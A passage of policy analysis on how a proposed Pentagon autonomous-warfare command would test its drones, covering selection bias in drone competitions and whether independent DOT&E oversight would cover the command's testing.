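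Competitions create another statistical problem. Suppose 20 types of drone each have a true success rate of 50%, and each makes ten attempts. There is about a two-thirds chance that at least one type will succeed eight or more times by luck. A buyer who relied on that score would overestimate the winning drone. The remedy is to have the winner retested, preferably by people with no stake in the choice, and to ignore its original score.

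### Who would judge the new command's weapons

The plans so far could let the organisations that field autonomous weapons run much of the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies the Pentagon's unmanned systems office as the body to watch for developmental testing. It names a joint task force, which also handles training and deployment, as the one to watch for operational testing. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.

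The armed services already test weapons they want to buy, so this would not be entirely new. Keeping testers close to users can also reveal problems early and speed up repairs. But an organisation with a deadline for fielding drones has a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably, even if everyone involved is honest. Separate reviewers are useful because they don't share that deadline.

It therefore matters whether DOT&E will approve the new command's test plans and see its data. Current law does not explicitly guarantee that oversight if the command buys drones through the middle tier of acquisition. The final arrangement is undecided. The command may need new laws to obtain all the buying powers Hegseth wants, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is uncertain. West and Strasiser wrote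 that Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has if Congress does not act.
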